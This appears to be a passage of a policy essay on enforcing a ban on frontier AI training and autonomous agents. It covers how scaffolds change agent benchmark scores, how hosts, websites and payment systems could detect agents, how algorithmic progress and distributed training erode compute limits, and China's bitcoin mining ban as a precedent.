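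The difference was mainly what the model could remember. The Standard harness let it keep only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

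The table adds coding results from Dan and colleagues and from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software.

| Test | Model | Worst scaffold tested | Best scaffold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, private games | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% |
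| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% |

Much of this pattern makes sense if fixing a bad scaffold helps more than improving a good one. A scaffold that loses track of the model's plans or gives it the wrong tools can waste much of the model's ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold built for programming and 34% with a general-purpose one. Once a scaffold handles the basics well, extra features seem to add less.

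METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found little benefit from the laboratories' own products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with a simple loop, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resamples of the results, about what chance would give. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. METR cautions that it adapted both products roughly, and that people normally use them interactively and check the work. *BankerToolBench* (2026) ran investment-banking tasks in three free scaffolds and also found that the choice of scaffold had only a modest effect on quality, although running times differed a lot.

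*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the best evidence that scaffolding matters. Starace tested five models on questions that require web searches and file reading, and expected the strongest models to depend least on their scaffolds. But the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, by 28 percentage points on the harder questions. The gap was only 14 points when Starace counted runs that had hit a software fault as failures. One of the three scaffolds, a simple loop, also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

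The type of task matters as well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds, on a scale where higher numbers mean more similar rankings. The score was 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark.

Small models may gain the most from a good scaffold. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran a two-billion-parameter model on an ordinary computer. It scored 0.82 out of 1 in their scaffold and 0.27 in the best of three other free ones. In the other scaffolds, the model usually stopped before finishing the task, and 53 of 54 runs ended within two minutes although they were allowed at least 90. Wang and Huang's scaffold checks whether the requested file exists and keeps the model from ending its run if it doesn't. They designed both the scaffold and the tasks, so an independent test might find a smaller advantage.

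### What this means for a ban

Better models clearly improve agents. The survey reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 73.2%. That 24-point gain is only slightly larger than the 20-point gap between the worst and best scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ban on training would therefore prevent a large part of the improvement in agents, but agents built on existing models would still get better for a while.

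Nobody knows to what extent a ban could reach agents that anyone can assemble. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 running in the company's free software, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's Standard harness. Strands ran the test itself to promote its product, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But if the claim is even roughly right, a regulator who had relied on the lower score would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

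This matters most for open weights, because a government can't recall them after somebody finds a better scaffold. Before allowing a release, a regulator should test the model in several good scaffolds and leave a safety margin for better ones built later. It couldn't realistically license the scaffolding itself, so it would do better to intervene at the model, where a company still controls it, and at the outside services the agent needs.

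### Agents that depend on a company's model

An agent is hosted if its model runs on a company's servers and local if the model runs on the user's own machine. In both cases, the loop that calls the model can run on a laptop. OpenClaw, for example, runs on the user's device, but many users connect it to a model over the internet.

A company that hosts the model can see much more than a cloud provider that only rents out chips. At every step, the loop sends the hosting company the whole list of messages, including the task, the earlier commands and their output. It could easily recognise most agents from these lists and from the speed of the requests.

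The company that runs the model would find it hard to tell whether a person is supervising an agent, because approval happens in the user's program and the company sees only the next request. It can't rely on message labels either, because mini-SWE-agent, a program by Lieret and colleagues, labels the output of each command as a message from the user. Switching off the feature that models use to call tools wouldn't help much, since mini-SWE-agent doesn't need it.

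An AI company could still limit how many steps an account may run, require identification for heavy use, or close the account. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside programs that imitated Claude Code to use its cheaper subscriptions. It did this to protect its prices, but a company could use similar methods to enforce a law. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June, every agent that depended on the model lost access at once.

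However, customers can switch to another company's model, which in mini-SWE-agent means changing a setting. China Innovation Watch reports that in late February Chinese models handled 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. It attributes this to demand from OpenClaw users. A ban would therefore have to cover every company that hosts a capable model, open or closed.

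Hardware limits which models people can run at home, but a local agent has no company behind it that could see or refuse its requests.

### What remains without searching homes

A local agent that only sorts files on its owner's computer may never be noticed. But an agent that shops, sends messages or breaks into a server must use other people's systems, and a ban could place duties on those who run them.

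Websites already limit how many requests a visitor can make and how many accounts one person can open. But an agent can use its owner's accounts, and a single careful agent that does so looks much like its owner to the site. In *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, thezvi quotes a warning that OpenClaw can control a browser in which its owner is already logged in. It has no separate account on WhatsApp, so it sends messages from the owner's number.

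Website owners have their own reasons to object to agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, alleging that Perplexity had disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity was easy to sue because it is a company with a product and an address.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier. Anyone dealing with the agent could use it to look up the system's safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from attack, and other companies are developing a method called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes a public key, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature.

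These schemes identify agents whose operators cooperate. An operator who wants to break the law can leave out the signature and make the agent imitate a person. To catch that agent, sites would have to ask everyone else to prove that they are human.

*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, describes a way to show a website that a real person is behind an account without revealing who it is. A trusted issuer gives each person one credential. A hobbyist could still lend his credential to his agent, but a firm that wanted 5,000 separate accounts would have to borrow or buy credentials from 5,000 people, some of whom would probably tell someone.

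Payments are one place to enforce a ban. European rules require a second check, such as approval on a phone, for many online payments. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both introduced systems that let shops recognise approved shopping agents. A ban could require banks to refuse other automated purchases unless the account holder had approved them. This would not stop agents that don't buy anything, and others could avoid it by using cryptocurrency.

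**Penalties after the fact.** The United States has some experience of banning software that anyone can assemble. The BOTS Act of 2016 forbids people to get around the purchase limits on ticket sites, which resellers often did with automated programs. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the act in January 2021, against three ticket brokers that had allegedly used bots and hundreds of accounts in false names. The brokers agreed to pay $3.7 million. The evidence came from ticket sales and accounts, so officials did not need to monitor fans' computers. However, the cases came more than four years after Congress banned the practice.

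### A firm that runs 5,000 agents

A company might use 5,000 agents to answer customers' emails, change their bookings and issue refunds, and claim that its staff supervise every command. If the agents are hosted, the model provider can see the traffic and the bill. China Innovation Watch says that OpenClaw takes 15 to 30 seconds per step, so 5,000 agents working at that speed would issue 10,000 to 20,000 commands a minute. If a person can properly approve one command every ten seconds, the company would need roughly 1,700 to 3,300 people approving commands at any moment. An inspector could check whether the claim was possible by comparing the logs with the payroll, without reading any emails.

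The firm could switch to an open model on its own servers. If one server with eight H100s could run 50 agents at a time, the firm would need 100 servers to run 5,000 agents. That is 800 H100s, which would cost about $32 million. MIRI's draft treaty would require the firm to declare these chips. A smaller model on several hundred gaming cards might escape that rule, but investigators could still find the firm through its employees, customers and bank account.

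Software companies have relied on informants for decades. Their trade association, BSA, offers rewards to people who report businesses for using unlicensed programs, and many of its leads come from current or former employees. A ban on autonomous agents could rely on informants too. Some firms would cheat, especially where only a few trusted people knew what the software did, but a large firm that cheated would be risking a lot to save on wages. Firms abroad would be harder to punish, although banks and websites could refuse to deal with them.

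### A hobbyist who runs one

A student could run a small open model on a gaming card at home to sort her email and look for cheap flights. Her computer would use no more electricity than it does for a game, and to the airline she would look like a customer who checks prices often. A company hosting the model could disconnect her, but if she runs it locally, nobody is likely to discover the agent unless she tells someone or it causes trouble.

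A government could make autonomous agents illegal even when individuals assemble them, and accept that it would rarely catch those people, as governments largely do with private copying of music. The law would still discourage companies from selling such agents, and it would let courts punish people whose agents did damage. That would probably be enough for a ban meant to stop agents from replacing workers or running large parts of the economy.

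The same student could tell her agent to attack a hospital. The police would investigate as they do with other computer crimes, using the hospital's records and the attacker's accounts, but they might never identify her. If an attack from a home computer could be catastrophic, a government that refused to search homes would have to stop developers from publishing models capable of such an attack.

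## How long would the chokepoints last?

Stopping developers from publishing dangerous models protects the public only while few organisations can train them. Four trends are making training easier to do or harder to detect, and a government would need a different response to each. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, developers are learning to train across distant machines, ordinary devices are getting faster, and more of a model's ability now comes from work done after the main training run.

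### Algorithms that need less compute

If an ability takes C operations to train today, and the requirement shrinks by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = C ÷ gᵗ

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the level at which California's law begins to apply. If the compute needed to train the same model falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 10²⁴ after 4.2 years, when the MIRI draft's limit no longer stops it. But estimates of the yearly factor range from about 1.6 to 60, so the same fall could take anywhere from about one year to a decade.

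Anson Ho and colleagues proposed the standard figure, 3, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares their figure with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025. Another group got about 3 from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the other group's is based on the cost of running models rather than training them.

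MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much faster rate, between 16× and 60× per year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the training that follows pre-training, and fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. This measures how quickly later developers can match what others have already done, which is the rate that matters for a ban. One commenter on the paper thought that 16× to 26× was a reasonable estimate of the yearly fall in compute needed to reach a benchmark score, but that it overstated progress in the algorithms themselves. Later developers can also train on a leading model's answers, and their compute totals don't include the compute used to build that model. If a ban stopped new frontier models, later developers would have no new models to learn from.

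*Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a much slower rate. The researchers trained small models with different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. From the oldest combination to the newest, the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.57 per year, and better data contributed more than better methods. But they used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and some improvements only help at larger scales. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning.

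Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that AI software improves severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but stresses how uncertain all such estimates are. A ban would probably slow this improvement, because laboratories would have less money and compute for experiments. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes that software would still improve by 50% a year under MIRI's draft treaty, an assumption made after correspondence with the treaty's drafters.

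| Yearly factor | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 years | Assumption about progress under the MIRI draft |
| 1.57 | 10.2 years | Experiment on small models, 2019–2025 |
| 3 | 4.2 years | Ho and colleagues, pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| 4 | 3.3 years | Amodei's guess |
| 6 | 2.6 years | A moderate reading of Epoch AI's range |
| 16 | 1.7 years | MIRI's low estimate of catch-up, 2023–2025 |
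| 60 | 1.1 years | MIRI's high estimate of catch-up |

The rates near the top of the table seem more relevant to a strict ban, and those near the bottom to a world without one. But progress could stay fast even under a ban if AI systems took over the research. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could find many improvements to training data by simple trial and error. People could try this with models they already have, and small trials don't need a large cluster.

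### Training over the internet

Large companies may eventually link several of their own data centres for one training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that companies could connect such sites through unused optical cables. Inspectors would have little trouble finding a dozen enormous data centres, but hundreds of small sites joined by ordinary internet connections would be much harder to find.

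When several machines train one model in the usual way, each holds a complete copy and works through its own batch of data. The machines then send one another the changes they have calculated for the weights, average them, and start on the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take about eight days over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. At that rate, the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

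Low-communication training avoids most of the traffic between machines. With DiLoCo, one such method, each machine works through as many as 500 batches alone before exchanging updates with the others, which reduces the traffic 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. Developers can shrink each exchange further by rounding the numbers from 32 bits to 4, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. The machines can also keep computing while they exchange updates.

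Copies of the model drift apart when they train separately, which wastes some of the computation. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the pattern continued, 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as one data centre to produce an equally good model.

So far, training runs over the internet have been small. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, used 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, the largest published run that uses DiLoCo, used 4.8 × 10²³. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-trained models used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used for internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used for frontier models was growing fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet training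 would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, mainly because the volunteers or small companies behind such projects would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have completed a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. In a more ambitious comparison, the Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These examples suggest that internet training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they are now.

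That forecast is reassuring for a ban on frontier training but not for a lower limit. Training Covenant-72B already took almost half the compute that the MIRI draft allows, and a run 50 times larger would use 24 times the limit.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* warned in 2025 that such training could spread dangerous abilities, weaken oversight and make models harder to shut down. A year later, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulated a determined developer training illegally across sites too small to require registration, and found that the developer could exceed every compute limit in force or under discussion. The hardware needed to exceed the MIRI draft's limit would cost under $2 million, compared with $31 million for the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and $3.8 billion for California's 10²⁶. Because distributed training is less efficient, the most expensive run would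 produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. It also assumes that the developer has nearly two years and all the training data it needs. These assumptions matter most for the largest runs. They matter much less for the result on the MIRI limit, since Covenant-72B has already come within about a factor of two of that limit.

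The same paper assesses ways to catch such a developer and rejects the two that would affect the public most. Slowing everyone's internet connection would be politically unacceptable, and monitoring internet traffic would probably not work, because most traffic is encrypted and the amounts of data are ordinary. It recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, inspecting suspected sites at short notice and investigating large purchases instead. A scattered project needs more chips and more staff than a single data centre, so there are more chances for somebody to talk. The Senate has already passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling.

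The paper also proposes that owners register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, whereas the MIRI draft counts only speed. Adding a memory limit would force an illegal project to use about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half. That would make cheating harder, but a rich company or a government could still afford to cheat.

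### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Chip registers don't cover ordinary devices, so a ban would have a serious gap if people could train a frontier model on phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that this would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, so the gap looks small for now. Ordinary chips have too little memory, and the delays between devices waste much of their computing power.

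*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains what governments would do under Plan A if the gap grew. At present rates, the total computing power of consumer devices will double by the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could make this happen sooner. If the total seemed likely to double, governments could introduce a cap-and-trade system, in which they limit the total and manufacturers trade shares of it. They could also require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, and let companies sell those chips without limit. Some devices would be more expensive, but people still wouldn't need a licence for a laptop.

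Plan A treats growth in the number of devices as the warning sign, but better algorithms would have the same effect. If the compute needed for today's frontier models fell threefold each year, the share of the world's devices required would drop from 5–10% to 0.05–0.1% in a little over four years. That would still be millions of phones and computers, which would be hard to recruit secretly. After another four years, the number required could be tens of thousands.

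Redesigning the chips may also be difficult, because phones and laptops increasingly run small AI models, and running a model uses much of the same arithmetic as training one. Limiting how fast chips communicate with one another would be easier, but training methods that need little communication make that limit less useful. Neither change would affect devices people already own.

Gaming cards are a more immediate problem than phones. The best ones are probably more than a tenth as fast as an H100 at AI work. The MIRI draft would probably count the most powerful desktop cards as AI chips, which would bring some individual buyers under its rules.

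The gains from better algorithms and cheaper hardware also multiply. The amount of computing a dollar buys in AI chips has recently grown by about 37% a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given ability to about a quarter each year. At that rate, a training run that cost $140 million to $200 million in 2025 would cost $120,000 to $170,000 five years later. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes that under the MIRI treaty hardware would improve by only 6% a year and software by 50%. The same run would then still cost $14 million to $20 million after five years.

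### Ability that comes after the main run

A limit on the size of a training run works best when most of a model's ability comes from one long run, but developers now do much more after that run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for a minority of companies' spending on research and development compute. A company could therefore keep its final run below a legal limit and use much more compute on everything else.

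Reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines better than pre-training does. A machine can generate attempts at a task with a copy of the model that is several updates old, so a slow connection matters less. In the INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines helped train a 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights.

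People can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer or try a problem many times. A limit on training wouldn't restrict this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of computing power supported nearly twice as much agent work as a year earlier. A ban that fixed the number of chips a company could use for agents would become looser every year without any change in the law.

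Lawmakers could count all the compute that went into a model instead of only the largest run. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP does this by counting all the compute that contributed to a model's output, and his separate speed limit covers inference. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is another partial answer. But if ten groups each add 9 × 10²² FLOP of training to the same open model, none exceeds that limit, although together they use nine times as much. A regulator would need a reliable record of each model's history to add up the total, and people who alter models anonymously have no reason to keep one.

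### Does it help that the leaders stay ahead?

The most advanced models are also improving. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. By the time a small company can train today's best model, the largest companies will probably have something much better.

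Several findings suggest that large companies keep this advantage even when good ideas are public. An MIT study, described in Robotics & Automation News (2026), estimates that 80–90% of frontier models' performance comes from their large and growing compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports research finding that the most important algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperforms its predecessor by a wider margin when developers use more compute. A reply to critics in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden breakthroughs that work far below frontier scale have been rare.

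The lead that better-equipped countries hold in AI protects against some dangers more than others. It helps prevent a rival state from gaining a military advantage. But a model that can help someone start a pandemic is just as capable of doing so when better models exist elsewhere, although those models might help to build defences. If a ban stops frontier training, the lead will also shrink, because the leaders will stop advancing while everyone else catches up.

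Plan A deals with this by letting the permitted frontier rise slowly. In one branch of its scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has around 200 million. One reader asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years if the rest of the world had paused only about a year short of superintelligence. The plan's side replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little.

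Some critics would rather dismantle the chip industry, including factories and lithography machines. One of the plan's authors thought this might work at least as well as Plan A, but warned that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips could be decisive if other countries had almost none. The same cluster would give a country little advantage if others had hundreds of millions.

### Lowering the limit

A government can also lower its compute limit as algorithms improve. The table shows when a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to each lower level to keep forbidding systems with the same ability. The rental costs use 2025 prices, and the last column is a rough judgement of who could afford a run of that size.

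| Limit in FLOP | If algorithms improve 3× a year | If they improve 1.5× a year | Cost to rent the chips | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Now | Now | $140–200 million | Frontier laboratories |
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | $14–20 million | Large companies, well-funded start-ups |
| 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 11.4 years | $1.4–2 million | Medium-sized companies |
| 10²³ | 6.3 years | 17 years | $140,000–200,000 | University groups, small companies |
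| 10²² | 8.4 years | 22.7 years | $14,000–20,000 | Many individuals |

With the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors need to deal with a few well-known companies. At 10²², the limit would apply to a graduate student with a modest grant, and one server with eight H100s could exceed it in about five weeks. Inspectors would have to look for single servers and perhaps collections of gaming cards, many of them in private homes. The surveillance argument's first premise is that small actors can do what the ban forbids, and each reduction in the limit makes that a little more accurate.

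Lowering the limit also would not affect models already trained lawfully under the old one. A legislature would probably act too late, because it would have to notice that algorithms had improved and then agree on a new number. It could write a schedule of reductions into the law or let an agency set the limit. But estimates of g vary so widely that a fixed schedule could easily be off by several years.

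### The case for a decade or two

Plan A does not expect the arrangement to last indefinitely. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, gives three reasons for achieving its aims within a decade or two in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

The chokepoints might stop working for three reasons. First, the agreement might collapse. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Second, a country could use chips that inspectors had missed, though by one estimate such a project would take more than ten years to become decisive. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide the few machines required, and countries could no longer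 verify that others were obeying. Alexander thinks cheap measures could slow this down, but stopping it completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of the economy.

Plan A would therefore use the time to make superintelligence safe. Companies would build more capable AI under joint supervision in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people. These systems would spend the following years helping work out how to control their successors, which the scenario introduces in 2040.

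The arithmetic supports the proposed timetable only if algorithmic progress slows a lot. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need only 1.7 × 10²¹ ten years from now, and one server could train it in about six days. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, the model would still need 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after ten years, which is too much for a single server. After twenty years it would need 3 × 10²², and the server could train it in under four months.

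Superintelligence may take more compute to begin with. If the first one took 10²⁸ FLOP, the slower rate would reduce the compute needed to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after twenty years, or about 30 years' work for one server. So the chokepoints might last two decades for a ban on superintelligence, if governments can slow research that much and nobody finds a radically better method. For a ban on systems near today's frontier, one decade looks more realistic.

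One supporter of a stricter version of the plan thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The restrictions would limit access to hardware, but algorithms could still improve.

### Restricting what researchers publish

Plan A proposes to slow algorithmic progress indirectly. Companies would have to publish their research, so they would have less reason to fund discoveries that competitors could copy immediately. The joint authority would also try to ensure that most improvement came from permitted increases in compute, which it could measure. But a company might still gain a lot from being first, and people with hidden chips could read every published discovery and use some of them to improve open models already in circulation.

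Some critics instead want penalties for spreading new algorithms. Under one version of the proposal, only researchers with security clearance could work with advanced knowledge, and American and Chinese officials would be stationed permanently in each other's laboratories. Its supporter points out that AI advanced largely because researchers gave their ideas away. Google, for example, published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Governments have some experience with such secrecy, since American law restricts what nuclear weapons experts can publish and lets officials keep certain patent applications secret.

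The MIRI draft's ban on some algorithmic research has a similar purpose. If algorithmic efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the compute needed for a given capability would take about eleven years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of about four.

One of Plan A's authors replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the companies' safety claims, though he would consider them with enough political support. Outside scientists can't check a laboratory's safety case if they aren't allowed to know how its model works. Officials would also struggle to decide what to censor. A paper about making a chatbot more pleasant to use might describe training data that also makes it more capable, and people might not notice until other developers had tried the data.

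The scarcity of enriched uranium has helped nuclear secrecy, because someone who learns how a bomb works still can't build one without the uranium. Chips would be a similar barrier for AI at first. But secrecy restrictions would matter most if someone found a method that needed very few chips, and then a single leak could defeat them, as it did with encryption software. Even without a leak, the American and Chinese governments would both know the method, and each could use it without the other finding out.

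## Do authoritarian states enforce technology bans better?

As a ban's compute limit falls, inspectors have to find smaller and more scattered sites. The surveillance argument assumes that authoritarian states would be better at this. China's attempts to suppress several technologies give some evidence about whether that is true.

### The supposed advantages

Authoritarian states already monitor their people. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how China combines facial recognition, phone tracking and payment data with a much older network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. In Xinjiang, the authorities have also made people install surveillance software on their own devices, according to Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*.

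Authoritarian states also have more control over companies. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required large platforms to register details of the algorithms that recommend content, and a major update can trigger a security review. China's privacy laws restrict what companies do with personal data, but Risse notes that the state can still obtain the data without independent oversight.

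In an authoritarian state, a company has little chance of overturning an order in court. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the public share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. In the United States, by contrast, a company sued the government within two weeks of the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline.

Finally, authoritarian leaders don't need public consent. They can close a profitable industry without winning a vote or worrying that its customers will remove them at the next election.

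These advantages make a government more able to enforce a ban, but it may not want to. The Strategist observes that authoritarian countries also have privacy and intellectual property laws, but enforce them laxly when they conflict with the national goal of developing AI.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

The closest precedent for an authoritarian ban on computing is China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, rewards computers that win a continuous guessing contest. Miners fill buildings with specialised machines and look for cheap electricity, much as the owners of AI data centres do. The combined guessing speed of all the machines is called the hashrate. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses a second.

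Chinese officials looked mainly at bitcoin miners' electricity use and finances. Inner Mongolia, which relies on coal power, closed 35 bitcoin mining companies between January and April 2021, according to South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown*. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reports that the region also set up a platform where people could inform on miners. Fortune (2021) reported in September that the national planning agency had told local officials to investigate abnormal power use, call in loans and end tax breaks.

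Nobody can count the machines directly, so the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance used location data from four mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share out the rewards. The four pools represented about 37% of the network's computing power (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*), so the estimates depend on their members being typical of all miners.

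The more recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells services to miners. Hashrate Index combines pool data with information on sales of mining machines and the software they run (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026), so the two series aren't strictly comparable.

| Date | China's share of world mining | China's hashrate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
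| September 2019 | 75.5% | – | Four pools |
| April 2021 | 46% | About 70 EH/s | Four pools |
| July–August 2021 | About 0% | About 0 | Four pools |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Four pools |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s | Four pools |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Blend |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Blend |

(The April 2021 hashrate is a rough calculation. The Cambridge data imply a world total of about 150 EH/s that January, and 46% of that is 69.)

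China's share had already fallen a long way before the ban, so the ban can't explain the whole decline. The apparent drop to zero is also misleading. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that miners could hardly have found or built enough secret sites in one month to bring the share back to 22%. The Centre thinks many had probably kept working, using virtual private networks (VPNs) to make their computers appear to be somewhere else.

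But many machines did stop. Rauchs (2021) reports in *Geographic shift* that the global hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. VPNs can't explain that fall, because a machine that hides its location still adds to the global total. So the ban closed a large industry within weeks. The global hashrate had almost recovered by the end of the year, as some miners moved their machines abroad and others resumed mining in China.

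Estimates for recent years differ. Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025), relaying a Reuters investigation, gives the data company CryptoQuant's estimate of China's share as 15–20%, somewhat above Hashrate Index's 14% at the time. By the third quarter of 2026 Hashrate Index had lowered its figure to 12.2%, which still put China third after the United States and Russia. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) attributes some of the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. China's hashrate fell by about a fifth between the last two rows of the table, while the world's fell by about 9%, so enforcement may have had some effect. However, the price of bitcoin had also halved since October 2025, and a falling price drives out owners of older machines first.

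If the figures in the table are roughly right, miners in China now make more guesses per second than they did before the ban, even though their share of the world total has fallen, because the machines have improved. A typical recent machine makes about 200 trillion guesses a second and draws 3.5 kilowatts, so 115 EH/s requires about 575,000 machines and 2 gigawatts of power, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. A cluster of 80 H100s draws about a 20,000th as much power and could reach the MIRI draft's limit in a year. If the Chinese state can overlook or tolerate that much illegal mining, its surveillance gives little assurance that it would find every such cluster.

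### How miners avoided the ban

For *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground*, Forkast interviewed a miner who called himself Lee. After the ban, he moved his own machines out of large mining farms in less than a month. By the time of the interview, he had more than 20 of them in five rural places, with a few in each house so their electricity use wouldn't stand out, and he used VPNs to hide their location. Other miners had moved into factories, such as metal processors, and bought power from the owners.

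Mining is unusually easy to scatter because the machines don't need to work together. Twenty machines in five villages earn about as much as twenty in one building, whereas training a model on scattered AI chips wastes some of their work. Running agents is more like mining, since each server can run its own agents independently. The mining ban is therefore better evidence about a ban on agents than about a ban on frontier training.

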